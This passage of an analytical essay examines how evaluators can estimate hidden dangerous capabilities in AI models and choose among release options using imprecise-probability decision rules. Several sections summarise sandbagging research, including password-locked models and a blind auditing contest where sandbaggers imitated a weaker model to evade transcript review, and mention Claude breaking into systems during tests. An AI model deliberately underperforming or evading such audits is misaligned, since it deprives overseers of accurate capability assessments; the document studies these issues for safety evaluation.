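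Part of the difference comes from how much was spent per run. An ordinary DeepSeek run cost $0.21, and a run under the best method cost $2.82, about thirteen times as much. A team that runs cheap rounds should expect a low d.

The study can't provide a *lower* limit on d, even for the best method, because that would require knowing everything the models could do, including whatever that method missed. Continuing helped less on the twenty harder tasks, where DeepSeek gained 1.20 points, than on the easier ones, where it gained 2.44. The results for harder tasks are probably the better guide, because evaluators tend to worry about abilities at the edge of what a model can do.

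### What happens when researchers hide the ability themselves?

If researchers plant an ability in a model themselves, they know how much there is to recover. They usually do this by password-locking, which means training the model to answer well if the prompt contains a certain password and badly if it doesn't. They can then give the model to someone who lacks the password and see how much of the ability that person recovers.

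Early results were encouraging. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) found that fine-tuning on a small number of good demonstrations often restored the locked ability, even when they came from a restricted domain. Reinforcement learning (rewarding the model for better answers) requires no demonstrations, only a way to judge the quality of answers, and it also often restored the ability, though less reliably.

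*The Elicitation Game*, presented at the ICML machine-learning conference in 2025, made password-locked models harder to unlock by adding circuit-breaking, a form of training that changes the model's internal activity as well as its answers when the password is missing. The paper compared prompting, fine-tuning and activation steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it runs. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from locked models with and without circuit-breaking, and steering failed. On a code-writing task, only fine-tuning recovered it from the circuit-broken model. Combining techniques seemed to help, and the paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible.

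Prompting therefore had a high d on the multiple-choice task and a d close to zero on the coding task, so a null result from prompting would have been good evidence about the multiple-choice ability but very little evidence about the coding ability.

In these studies the researchers knew which models they had locked. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) came closer to an evaluator's real position by running a blind contest. A red team at AISI prepared five models, and a blue team of three or four people had to work out which were sandbagging. Two were sandbaggers, which scored at least ten percentage points higher on some test when given a password. The other three were benign but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to confuse the blue team.

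After 160 person-hours of reading transcripts, prompting and examining the models' internal activity, the blue team had classified only one of the five models correctly. It had missed one sandbagger and wrongly labelled all three benign models as sandbaggers. Reading transcripts failed because the red team had trained its sandbaggers to imitate a real, weaker model. Probes, which are simple classifiers meant to detect signs of deception in a model's internal activity, did better, but the double negatives caused errors.

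The blue team then got another 80 hours and permission to train the models. This exposed the sandbagger the team had missed, although the team still misclassified three of the five. Training was far better at eliciting abilities than at detecting sandbaggers. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored every sandbagger's full performance, but it sometimes improved benign models too, so a rise in score didn't prove that a model had been holding back. This matters less to an evaluator who cares only about D, because the ability is real either way, but the demonstration might have taught the model something it couldn't do before.

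Taylor and colleagues say they had too few models to estimate detection rates. A technique that worked on only 22% of such models would still succeed on two out of two about one time in twenty, so two successes rule out only very low rates for this kind of model.

The content of the demonstration was also crucial. Training the models on tasks where they weren't sandbagging didn't restore their performance on the tasks where they were, and neither did training them not to refuse requests. This seems to conflict with the 2024 finding that demonstrations from a restricted domain were often enough. A likely explanation is that training on a task the model already does without sandbagging creates no pressure to change its behaviour elsewhere. The successful technique therefore needs a correct solution to the kind of task the model is sandbagging on, which an evaluator may not have.

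Newer work still relies on planted abilities. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) uses a password-locked model and a circuit-broken one. Its method compares a model's internal activity when it is sandbagging with its activity when it is honest. A real evaluator wouldn't know the password, so the authors approximate honesty by writing the beginning of the model's answer for it, which recovers part of the ability. This sensibly avoids cheating, but it means the method starts from a partial success and has nothing to compare if no simple trick brings out any of a natural capability.

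### Would natural abilities come out as easily?

A password lock is usually a small amount of training added to a model that already had the complete ability, so understandably a little more training can remove it. Natural headroom is often different. The agents in *Stopping Is Not the Limit* lacked a finished skill. They needed more time and a better way of handling their notes to put an attack together, and a demonstration may not provide either.

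Taylor and colleagues warn that locked models may be easier to elicit than models whose sandbagging comes from goals that emerged in training or from reasoning about their situation. The opposite is also possible, because a model that reasons its way to sandbagging may reveal this in its visible reasoning, while a model that researchers trained directly to underperform has no need to reason about it. An evaluator therefore can't take the recovery rate for planted abilities and subtract a safety margin, since it's unknown whether that rate is too high or too low for models that sandbag without being trained to.

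AISI adds that current elicitation methods are often inconsistent and transfer poorly between models and tasks. A value of d measured on last year's model may therefore not apply to this year's, whether or not the capability was planted.

There is also a mathematical reason to expect low values of d. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024), in *Quantifying detection rates for dangerous capabilities*, place dangerous abilities on a single scale of severity. Their test sensitivity r(u) is the rate at which a set of tests detects ability at level u, and tests above the model's true level always fail. If the threshold is at T and the model's true level is y, the chance of detecting that it has crossed the threshold is

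d = 1 − exp(−∫ r(u) du), with the integral running from T to y.

Only tests between the threshold and the model's true level can reveal the crossing. If the model is barely past the threshold, almost none of the tests are in that gap. If sensitivity is constant and a model one unit past the threshold has a d of 0.5, a model 0.1 units past it has a d of about 0.07, and a model 0.01 units past it has a d of about 0.007. So if D means "past the threshold by any amount", d can be arbitrarily close to zero, however good the tests are.

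A safety buffer would fix this. For a related reason, Davidson and colleagues suggest that developers apply protective measures at a level of ability below the one they consider hazardous. If the developer acts on any ability found within one unit below the threshold, every truly dangerous model is at least one unit past the trigger, and d is at least 0.5 in the illustration. The buffer works only if somebody has measured the sensitivity. Bova and colleagues expect that accurately quantifying their estimator's distribution will usually be difficult, and they give no measured values.

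### How well can anyone estimate p?

*The Elicitation Game* points out that people have elicited latent capabilities from models many times, sometimes long after release. This is a good reason not to set p at zero. These cases don't give a rate, because nobody keeps a list of the models where elicitation found nothing new.

Another approach is to predict how well a model could do on harder problems from how it solves easy ones. *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) tested this on past releases. The most successful method had a language model compare pairs of transcripts. For sixteen models from late 2025 and early 2026, its squared error was about a fifth of the error from assuming that each new model was as good as the average of its predecessors. It was less dependable for earlier releases. In maths and science it failed to beat that assumption in four of ten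 half-year periods, and language models from late 2024, used as judges, underestimated the first reasoning models, which appeared in early 2025. The method therefore gives a reasonable central guess for p but a poor upper limit, because it is accurate for ordinary releases but too low when a new kind of model appears.

Developers' documents describe some of their elicitation effort but give little information about how much capability remains unelicited. *Claude Opus 4.6* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on that model's system card, reports that Anthropic considered one evaluation "under-elicited" enough to undermine confidence in the result. Anthropic also had a model review a random sample of 1,000 transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests for signs of sandbagging or refusal. Even if the review found no sandbagging, up to 0.3% of transcripts could still contain sandbagging that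 the reviewing model would recognise, and others could contain sandbagging that it would miss. No 2026 system card appears to estimate how much capability further elicitation would add.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, but lists among its limitations that these capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes. It grades other claims "somewhat unlikely" or "very unlikely". Such words accurately reflect the state of the evidence, but an evaluator can't tell from them whether p is above or below 0.04, the threshold at which the choice between release and restriction changes in the running example.

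METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, assessed Anthropic's February report in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*. It concluded that Anthropic had not adequately supported its claim that the risk was very low. Models had reached the top of most of the autonomy tests, so the judgement about capability rested mainly on a survey of sixteen staff. People who work with a model every day know a lot about it, but their evidence overlaps too much to count as sixteen separate investigations.

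The METR review that bears most on d is *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm low as of July. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities rather than to safeguards or alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

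That last doubt is about power, because a reassuring report from methods that would miss a higher risk is like a null result from a round with a low d. Hidden headroom could also undermine the reviewers' own reason for agreeing, which depends on the models being as limited as they appear. Their doubt is an expert judgement about misalignment, though, not a measurement of d. The review was fairly light, and Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but METR says that it made no redactions and that the conclusions didn't change.

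METR had much more access for its later *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026), which drew on extensive non-public data. METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The additional information didn't settle whether they had, which is a good argument for treating p as a range.

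Releasing a model also provides evidence, but too late to inform the decision to release it. When METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's sabotage risk report for Claude Opus 4.6 in March, it drew some of its confidence from the fact that weeks of public use had produced no dramatic new demonstration of capability. Public use is a huge round of elicitation, probably with a higher d than anything a testing team could manage.

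### Does any result keep d above zero?

One way to learn about a search's power on natural cases is to repeat the search. Anthropic did this, more or less by accident, when it looked for occasions on which Claude had broken into real computer systems during tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that a scan of about 141,000 transcripts led to three incidents but left out a set of transcripts that contained a fourth. A wider scan of about 481 million transcripts found all four again and no others as serious. The original scan therefore caught at most three quarters of the incidents. The wider scan caught four out of four, but Anthropic already knew about them, and an incident that both scans missed would not appear in either count.

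Evaluators could use the same design on purpose by having two teams test a model separately. The share of the first team's discoveries that the second team also made would estimate the second team's power. The estimate would cover only abilities that somebody can find, and it would be too high if both teams thought alike.

| Result | Does it bound p? | Does it bound d? |
|---|---|---|
| Davidson and colleagues: gains in compute terms | No, the distance to the threshold is missing | No |
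| *Stopping Is Not the Limit*: gains after the first stop | No, but it shows that natural headroom is common on one benchmark | From above only: at most about half for runs that end when the agent stops |
| *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* and *The Elicitation Game* | No | For planted abilities only, and it varies by technique and task |
| Taylor and colleagues: blind contest | No | For planted abilities only: at least about 0.22, from two models |
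| Bova and colleagues: theoretical model | No | No, but it implies that d is near zero just past a threshold |
| *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* | No, it gives a central guess that can be too low for new kinds of model | No |
| METR's reviews | No, but they show that informed readers disagree | No, they express doubt without a number |
| Anthropic's incident scans | No | For searching transcripts only |

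None of these results supports a lower bound on d above zero for a dangerous capability that nobody planted. The best an evaluator can do is extrapolate from the planted cases and state the assumptions. Let w be the chance that a hidden D behaves like a password-locked ability, and let c be the rate at which a round recovers locked abilities. Then d is at least w × c, even if a round never finds D in the other cases. If c is at least 0.22, the running example's lower limit of 0.01 on d requires w to be at least 0.045, or about one in 22.

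Many evaluators would accept odds like that, at least if they can fine-tune the model and have a correct demonstration to train it on. But w is a judgement that no experiment has measured. Someone who thinks a natural capability might have nothing in common with a planted one can set w to zero. The lower limit on d is then also zero, and at that limit a null result doesn't change p.

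## What do Gamma-maximin, E-admissibility and maximality recommend?

An evaluator who keeps a range of probabilities has a range of expected losses for each option, and needs a rule for comparing them. Decision theorists mostly discuss three rules. Gamma-maximin ranks options by their highest expected loss. E-admissibility keeps every option that is best under at least one probability in the range. Maximality excludes an option only if a single alternative is better under every probability in the range.

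The differences are easier to see without the doubt about power. Suppose, then, that the team has one round left, that everyone agrees on d = 0.5, and that p can be anything from 0.01 to 0.10. "Continue" here means running that round and releasing after a null result, which by the earlier formula has an expected loss of 1 + 520p. (Whether the evaluator would still want to release by then is a question about repeated decisions.)

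| | Expected loss | p = 0.01 | p = 0.075 | p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,000p | 10 | 75 | 100 |
| Continue | 1 + 520p | 6.2 | 40 | 53 |
| Restrict | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

### Gamma-maximin

Write M for the credal set, L(a) for the loss from option a, and E_P for an expected value under the distribution P. Gamma-maximin recommends the option with the smallest value of

max E_P(L(a)), taken over all P in M.

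The name Gamma-maximin comes from calling the credal set Γ and maximising the minimum expected gain. With losses, the rule minimises the maximum expected loss. That maximum is 100 for release, 53 for continue and 40 for restrict, so Gamma-maximin requires the evaluator to restrict.

The standard justification for Gamma-maximin comes from Gilboa and Schmeidler's *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior*. They listed conditions on how a person ranks options and proved that anyone who meets them chooses as if applying this rule to a closed convex set of probabilities. Most of the conditions are familiar, such as being able to rank any two options. A less familiar one is uncertainty aversion, which means that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them is at least as good as either, because the mixture may hedge.

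The other unusual condition, certainty-independence, weakens an assumption of ordinary expected utility theory. Under that assumption, someone who prefers f to g must still prefer f when a coin toss may replace whichever they choose with a third option h. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when h has the same result in every state, because such an h can't hedge either option. The weaker condition lets the preference change when h's result varies by state, since h might then hedge g better than f.

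Jansen, Schollmeyer and Augustin (2018) point out in *Quantifying Degrees of E-admissibility in Decision Making with Imprecise Probabilities* that Gamma-maximin has two older rules as limiting cases. If the credal set contains a single distribution, Gamma-maximin reduces to minimising expected loss. If the set contains every distribution, it becomes Abraham Wald's maximin principle, which compares options only by their worst-case loss.

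Jansen and colleagues also describe an intermediate case, which suits an evaluator who has a best guess but doesn't fully trust it. Suppose the evaluator guesses p = 0.02 and gives that guess a weight of 1 − ε, leaving a weight of ε for any other probability. The highest value of p in the resulting set is 0.02(1 − ε) + ε. With d still at 0.5, Gamma-maximin recommends continuing if that value is below 0.075, which means ε is below about 5.6%, and restricting if ε is larger.

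In the running example, release and continue both get worse as p rises, and restrict stays the same, so the worst case is always p = 0.10. Gamma-maximin therefore gives the same recommendation as an ordinary expected-loss calculation with p = 0.10. The lower end of the range has no effect, even if it is as low as one in a million. Lowering the upper end from 0.10 to 0.07 would change the recommendation.

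In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) used Gamma-maximin for automated decisions. They trained a predictor that gives a credal set for each case, then applied the rule to the part of the loss above a threshold. Across classification tasks, shifted data and reinforcement learning, their method avoided catastrophic decisions with little reduction in expected performance. But the width of their credal sets depends on the number of similar training examples, and an evaluator of hidden capabilities has no such examples.

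### E-admissibility and maximality

Isaac Levi introduced E-admissibility in 1974 (the E stands for "expectation"). An option a is E-admissible if

there is a P in M such that, for every option b, E_P(L(a)) ≤ E_P(L(b)).

If we picture the credal set as a committee, each member names a favourite option, and the E-admissible options are those that at least one member names. In the example, members who put p below 0.075 name continue, and members who put it above 0.075 name restrict. No member names release, because it would be the best option only if p were below 1/480, or about 0.002, and every value in the range is well above that.

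Maximality is mainly associated with Peter Walley, although Levi and the economist Amartya Sen, among others, had studied the same idea under different names. An option a is maximal if

for every option b, there is a P in M such that E_P(L(a)) ≤ E_P(L(b)).

Maximality compares options in pairs, and removes an option only if the same alternative has a lower expected loss under every probability in the credal set. (Walley also removes an option if an alternative is at least as good in every state and better in at least one.) Continuing instead of releasing lowers expected loss by 480p − 1, which is between 3.8 and 47, so release is removed. Restricting instead of continuing lowers it by 520p − 39, which ranges from −33.8 to 13. Which of the two is better therefore depends on p, so both remain.

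The savings can be read as prices. An evaluator who holds this range would pay up to 3.8 to swap immediate release for the final round, but has no settled reason to pay anything to swap continuing for restricting, or the reverse.

Comparing the savings is more informative than comparing the ranges of loss. Release runs from 10 to 100 and continue from 6.2 to 53, which overlap a good deal. Interval dominance, a weaker rule that Troffaes describes, excludes an option only if its best expected result is worse than another option's worst, so it would exclude nothing here. But p can't be 0.01 for release and 0.10 for continue at the same time, and at any one value of p, continuing is better.

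E-admissibility and maximality differ in the order of their quantifiers. An option is E-admissible if a single distribution in the set gives it an expected loss no higher than that of any rival. Maximality requires only that, for each rival, some distribution in the set gives the option an expected loss no higher than that rival's, and this distribution can differ from rival to rival. An E-admissible option is therefore always maximal, since the same distribution can be used for every rival.

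With only two options, E-admissibility and maximality are identical, because an option meets either criterion exactly when it does at least as well as the other under some distribution in the credal set. Any option that Gamma-maximin recommends is also maximal, provided the credal set is closed. If another option were better under every distribution, its highest expected loss would be lower too, and Gamma-maximin would not have recommended the first.

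So with one round left, all three criteria exclude immediate release. Gamma-maximin requires restriction, while the other two permit either continuing or restricting.

### A compromise that no probability supports

E-admissibility and maximality can give different recommendations when the evaluator has a middle option. Suppose the last round is no longer available, but the developer can make a limited release, perhaps by giving vetted customers the full model and everyone else a restricted one. The limited release has a loss of 25, plus another 400 if the model has D, so its expected loss is 25 + 400p.

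| | Expected loss | p = 0.01 | p = 0.04 | p = 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 1,000p | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Limited release | 25 + 400p | 29 | 41 | 65 |
| Restrict | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |

The limited release is better than restriction if p is below 0.0375, and better than full release if p is above about 0.0417. No value of p meets both conditions, so the limited release is never the best option and isn't E-admissible. It is still maximal, because neither alternative is better throughout the range. Full release is worse at p = 0.10, and restriction is worse at p = 0.01.

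Putting a distribution over p doesn't justify the limited release, because only the distribution's mean would matter, and the mean is another value in the range. Anyone who chooses the limited release must therefore have a reason other than a probability.

One such reason is a wish to avoid large mistakes. At p = 0.10, full release is 60 worse than the best option, and at p = 0.01, restriction is 30 worse. The limited release is never more than 25 worse. Bradley's *How to Choose Among Choice Functions* suggests a rule of this kind, which minimises the largest shortfall, or regret, over the credal set. Here it recommends only the limited release. With one round left, it recommends continuing, because the largest regret from continuing is 13, compared with 33.8 from restricting.

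### What does a lottery change?

Suppose the evaluator could also let chance decide, releasing with probability 40% and restricting with probability 60%. The expected loss would be

0.4 × 1,000p + 0.6 × 40 = 24 + 400p.

This is exactly 1 less than the limited release at every value of p, so the lottery is always better than the limited release, even though neither of the options it mixes is always better on its own. The same holds throughout the range of p for a lottery with any chance of release between about 36.7% and 41.7%.

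A graph of expected loss against p shows why the chance of release is 40%. The line for full release rises, the line for restriction is flat, and they cross at p = 0.04, where both have a loss of 40. Every lottery between them is a straight line through that crossing, with a slope that depends on the chance of release. The line for limited release has a slope of 400 and passes 1 unit above the crossing. A lottery with a 40% chance of full release has the same slope, so its expected loss is 1 unit lower than that of limited release at every value of p.

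Such a lottery always exists if the credal set is closed. Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues prove in *Extensions of Expected Utility Theory and Some Limitations of Pairwise Comparisons* that if no distribution in a closed set makes an option best, then some mixture of the E-admissible options beats it under every distribution in the set. Conversely, no lottery can beat an E-admissible option under every distribution. A lottery's expected loss is an average of the expected losses of the options it mixes, and under a distribution that makes the E-admissible option best, none of those losses is lower than that option's own.

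Walley had already concluded that E-admissibility and maximality permit the same options once every lottery is available. An evaluator who applies maximality and is willing to randomise will therefore exclude the limited release too, because the lottery now counts as an alternative. The two criteria can differ only when the evaluator can't or won't randomise.

Troffaes thinks there is reason to doubt that a merely maximal option is optimal if a lottery over other options would be better. Bradley replies that when a person is choosing from a particular menu, it is odd to judge an option by how it compares with options that are not on the menu. Bradley is right if the lottery is unavailable, and it may well be, since a developer might be unable to tell a regulator that it had decided by random draw whether to release a possibly dangerous model. The reason for keeping the limited release is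 then institutional, and the evaluator should say so, because the lottery that was ruled out has a lower expected loss on every view in the range.

A partial rollout is no substitute for the lottery, because releasing the model to 40% of users differs from releasing it to everyone with a probability of 40%. If the model can help someone build a weapon, one malicious user may be enough, so a 40% rollout could carry most of the danger of a full one.

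The exact losses matter at least as much as the choice of criterion. If the fixed part of the limited release's loss were 23 instead of 25, the limited release would be the best option for p between about 0.038 and 0.0425, and both E-admissibility and maximality would permit it. An evaluator who can't estimate losses to within a few units can't tell whether the limited release is best for any p. Maximality permits the limited release until the fixed part reaches 36, when the 40% lottery is better by 12 at every value of p. That seems too lenient, but E-admissibility seems too strict in ruling out the limited release at 25, when the lottery is better by only 1.

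Jansen and colleagues propose a criterion between E-admissibility and maximality, with an adjustable tolerance. Like maximality, it allows an option to be justified against different rivals using different distributions, but only if those distributions are close together. In the example, the limited release is at least as good as restriction at p = 0.0375 and at least as good as full release at p = 0.0417. These are the closest such values, so a tolerance of about 0.0042 in p would be enough to permit the limited release. With a fixed part of 35, the closest values would be 0.0125 and 0.0583, which are more than half the width of the range apart. The evaluator still has to choose the tolerance, but can see how much disagreement the compromise depends on.

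### The case against Gamma-maximin

Schervish and colleagues show that all three criteria avoid the crudest sort of irrationality, which is accepting bets that together are certain to lose money. This holds for any finite collection of bets that a criterion strictly favours over not betting. A collection that lost in every state would have a negative expected value under every distribution, so at least one of its bets would have a negative expected value under some distribution in the credal set, and no criterion would have strictly favoured that bet. Gamma-maximin faces more specific objections.

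Gamma-maximin may recommend an option that no probability in the credal set supports. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, the probability of a state lies between 0.25 and 0.75. One bet pays 1 if the state occurs, another pays 1 if it doesn't, and a third option pays 0.4 regardless. Gamma-maximin recommends the sure 0.4, because each bet might have an expected value of only 0.25. But whatever the probability is, at least one of the bets has an expected value of 0.5 or more. E-admissibility permits the two bets and excludes the sure payment, while maximality permits all three options. Tossing a fair coin to choose between the bets would give an expected value of 0.5 whatever the probability of the state.

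This can't happen in the release decision as described. Gamma-maximin recommends whichever option is best at p = 0.10, and 0.10 is in the range, so that option is E-admissible. The bets in the example can hedge each other because their worst cases are at opposite ends of the range, whereas release, limited release and continue all have their worst cases at the same end.

Teddy Seidenfeld's main objection to Gamma-maximin concerns decisions made in sequence. The rule violates the independence assumption of expected utility theory, so a person's preference between two options can reverse when a coin toss might replace both with the same third option. Someone who follows the rule may make plans they later abandon, and may even pay to avoid free information. Neither problem can arise in a release decision with no further tests, because it has no later stage.

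In *Choosing How to Choose*, Pettigrew, Campbell-Moore and Konek (2025) give a version of the objection that doesn't need a sequence of choices. They ask whether a decision rule would recommend itself to someone who doesn't yet know which decision they will face. In a simple test with the evaluator's two tickets, a coin toss determines which of two choices the evaluator will face. One is between the D ticket and 0.03 in cash, and the other is between the opposite ticket and 0.93 in cash. Gamma-maximin recommends the cash in both cases, because the tickets' lowest expected values are 0.01 and 0.90.

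Before the toss, however, a plan to take the cash is worth 0.48, the average of 0.03 and 0.93. A plan to take whichever ticket comes up is worth half of p plus half of 1 − p, or 0.50 whatever p is. Gamma-maximin therefore recommends the plan to take the ticket, then recommends breaking it once the coin has landed. Pettigrew and colleagues find the same pattern in Ellsberg's problem and hold that no rule that undermines itself this way can be correct. E-admissibility and maximality avoid this conflict, because someone who sticks to a single probability from the set will follow their advice about both individual decisions and plans.

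The worry is realistic, because developers do write policies before they know which models they will have to decide about. But it applies only if a rise in p makes some options under the policy worse and others better. If every option gets worse (or no better) as p rises, the worst case is always the top of the range, and Gamma-maximin again amounts to minimizing expected loss at that value, which is always self-consistent. If the policy also covered whether to give the model to people defending computer networks, the worst case for that decision would be a low p, because the capability would be an advantage there.

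A Gamma-maximin recommendation does not show how much it depends on the width of the range, which matters even for a single release. Troffaes notes that under E-admissibility and maximality, a smaller credal set can remove permitted options but never add any. If new evidence lowered the top of the evaluator's range from 0.10 to 0.05, the permitted options would shrink from continue and restrict to continue alone. Gamma-maximin would switch from requiring restriction to requiring another round. A reader who saw only "restrict" in the first report would have had no warning that continuing was a serious option.

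Troffaes grants that the rule suits someone interested only in the most pessimistic solution. That may describe a safety team that guards against the worst defensible estimate while others are responsible for the benefits of release. The rule is harder to defend for someone who weighs both the risks and the benefits, because a loss of 40 from restriction is also a real loss. If p is 0.01, an evaluator who restricts instead of running the last round gives up 33.8 to protect against a case in which continuing would have been only 13 worse.

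### Are pairwise comparisons enough?

Maximality compares options two at a time, and the result for a pair never depends on what else is available. E-admissibility compares each option with all the others at once. Schervish and his coauthors treat this difference as an objection to maximality, while Bradley treats it as an objection to E-admissibility.

Schervish and colleagues show that pairwise comparisons can miss part of what a person believes, even when the person may randomise. Their example has three states and a credal set with a piece of its edge missing. Three options tie at one distribution on the missing piece, with probabilities 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4. Without that distribution, one of the options is never best, but neither of the other two, nor any lottery between them, beats it at every distribution in the set. E-admissibility excludes this option unless the missing distribution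 is put back, while maximality permits it in both cases.

The same paper shows that Gamma-maximin misses even more. Suppose an evaluator accepts every value of p from 0.01 up to, but not including, 0.04. Release then has a lower expected loss than restriction under every accepted value. But the expected loss from release comes arbitrarily close to 40, so Gamma-maximin, which compares upper limits, treats the two options as tied.

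These results matter to the theory because they show that two people can agree on every pairwise comparison and still hold different beliefs. They hardly matter for a release decision, because no evidence could lead an evaluator to accept every value below 0.04 and reject 0.04 itself. When the range includes its endpoints, pairwise comparisons fail only in the way they do for the limited release, and adding lotteries to the options fixes that.

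Bradley's objection to E-admissibility is more relevant to practice. Someone who would choose steak over fish, and would also choose steak over chicken, should presumably still be willing to choose steak when all three are available. Sen called this condition gamma (it is unrelated to Gamma-maximin), and Bradley calls it union consistency. E-admissibility violates it. For example, it permits the limited release when the only alternative is restriction, and when the only alternative is full release, but not when both alternatives are available.

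A review board using E-admissibility would keep the limited release when comparing it only with restriction or only with full release. It would then have to drop the limited release when considering all three options together, even without new information. Under maximality, the board can compare the options in pairs, in any order, and keep its conclusions.

The violation has a good explanation, though. On Monday, the case for the limited release was that p might be below 0.0375. On Tuesday, it was that p might be above 0.0417. Either is reasonable to believe, but p can't be both, and only someone who believed it was both would prefer the limited release to both alternatives. The food example has no such conflict, because someone who likes steak best has the same reason for choosing it every time. *Coping Rationally with Ambiguity* (Nehring, 2009) argues more broadly that a rational response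 to ambiguity aims for robustness, and that robust choice depends on the context and may legitimately violate the usual consistency conditions.

Bradley's regret rule has a similar but worse problem. Between the limited release and restriction, it recommends restriction, whose largest regret is 11, compared with 25 for the limited release. If we add full release to the menu, it recommends the limited release instead, so an option that nobody ends up choosing reverses the ranking of the other two. E-admissibility can exclude more of the existing options when the menu grows, but it never brings back one that it had already excluded.

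On balance, E-admissibility is the better rule for judging the limited release when the lottery is available or the margin is large. Maximality is easier to apply to a long list of options, and it is safer when the losses are rough estimates because it doesn't rule out a sensible compromise over a difference of 1. The two rules give the same answer in the running example with one round left.

### Options that barely survive

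Both criteria can also be too permissive. Bradley illustrates this with a coin whose bias is completely unknown. One bet pays £1 if the next toss lands heads, and another pays £1 if the next ten tosses all land heads. The second bet is never better than the first and usually much worse. But adding even a penny to the second bet's payoff, whatever happens, makes it better than the first if the coin can never land heads, so both E-admissibility and maximality permit it. Gamma-maximin requires it, because its worst expected value is a penny and the first bet's is zero.

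The same problem arises when power is uncertain again and d ranges from 0.01 to 0.5 instead of being fixed at 0.5. If p and d are both 0.01, the final round saves less than it costs, so release is the best option. Because the credal set includes that pair of values, E-admissibility and maximality both permit release, even though skipping the round never saves more than about 0.9 and could lose as much as 47.

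Gamma-maximin still requires restriction, but only because restriction is an available option. If the evaluator could only release immediately or run the round first, the worst expected losses would be 100 and 100.04 respectively, so Gamma-maximin would require immediate release. That choice would give up a possible reduction in loss of 47 to avoid an increase of 0.04 in the worst case. Minimising regret recommends the round, which is more sensible here.

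This is the most serious of the objections for a single release decision, because it depends on something evaluators don't know. It also affects what they should tell the people who act on their advice. Bradley compares a permissive criterion to a vegetarian reading a menu, who rules out the dishes with meat without implying that the rest are equally good. Bradley accepts this view for lack of a stricter rule without flaws. It makes being permitted necessary for a reasonable choice but not sufficient. An evaluator who reports that E-admissibility or maximality "permits release" has therefore reported only that the evidence did not rule release out.

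To rule out immediate release, the evaluator needs to establish a higher minimum for d. If p is at least 0.01, the final round beats immediate release throughout the range only if d is above about 0.104. The published evidence on natural capabilities doesn't establish a minimum that high, so release was ruled out in the simple version of the example because of the agreement that d was 0.5, not because of the choice of criterion.

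## What should be done when several options remain permitted?

With one round left and d agreed at 0.5, E-admissibility and maximality both permit the evaluator to continue or to restrict, and neither criterion ranks the two options. The evaluator also has no grounds for thinking that they are equally good, which is what a tie would require.

Suppose the developer finds slightly cheaper safeguards, so that restriction costs 39 instead of 40. An evaluator who was sure that p was 0.075 would have seen a tie at 40. The saving would break that tie in favor of restricting, which now costs 39, while continuing costs 39.96. (Continuing also gets a little cheaper because a find leads to restriction.) For an evaluator whose p ranges from 0.01 to 0.10, neither option becomes better across the whole range. Continuing is still better if p is below about 0.073 and restricting is still better if p is above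 that, so the options remain what philosophers call incomparable.

In this example, even a large change in the cost of restriction may not narrow the choice to one option, because the criteria permit both at any cost from about 6 to about 54.

Behaviourists deny that indecision differs from indifference, since everyone eventually has to choose something. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy answers them with this small-improvement test. It also reports Jon Williamson's complaint that incomparability leads to paralysis, and replies that one reason for using sets of probabilities was to represent incomparable options. That is a fair defence of representing beliefs this way, but the evaluator still has to decide what to do with the model.

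### Ways to finish the decision

The table shows the results of applying several methods to the last round, first with d agreed at 0.5 and then with d anywhere from 0.01 to 0.5. In the second case the criteria also permit immediate release.

| Method | d = 0.5 | d from 0.01 to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick freely | Continue or restrict | Any of the three |
| Security test (lowest worst expected loss) | Restrict: 40, against 53 for continue | Restrict: 40, against 100 for release and 100.04 for continue |
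| Smallest maximum regret | Continue: 13, against 33.8 for restrict | Restrict: 33.8, against 60 for release and 60.04 for continue |
| Midpoint of each range | Continue: 29.6, against 40 for restrict | Restrict: 40, against 42.5 for continue and 55 for release |
| Default of restricting | Restrict | Restrict |
| Collect evidence on d | No decision | At best, excludes release |

When d is uncertain, every method that produces a decision leads to restricting. The choice of method matters more when the evaluator knows d fairly well.

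Picking freely is hard to fault in a single decision, but it makes a poor policy. Suppose two similar models have the same unknown p, and the evaluator continues with one and restricts the other. Unless p is exactly 0.075, the evaluator could have done better by treating both models alike, and the developer of the restricted model would probably object to the unequal treatment. Isaac Levi accepted this kind of inconsistency. In a passage that Elga quotes, he denied that a rational person is obliged to use the same distribution in two different decisions.

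E-admissibility is only the first stage of Levi's rule. The second stage narrows the permitted options using further conditions that depend on the person's values. One such condition is a security test, which picks the permitted option with the least bad worst case. In the example, it selects restricting, whether "worst case" means the highest expected loss or the worst single outcome (a loss of 1,001 if the round misses a dangerous model). Gamma-maximin gives the same answer. The security test differs only in that it can't choose an option the first stage has excluded.

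The midpoint method treats the evaluator as if p were 0.055. Elga objects that this defeats the purpose of having a range. If the evidence can't fix a probability of exactly 0.055, it would be strange for it to fix the price of a bet at exactly that figure. In *Imprecise Credences and Acceptance*, the philosopher Sarah Moss proposes instead that a person with imprecise credences should identify with a precise one when deciding. An evaluator who identifies with 0.05 will continue, and one who identifies with 0.09 will restrict. This proposal doesn't settle which number the evaluator should identify with, though it may describe how undecided people manage to act.

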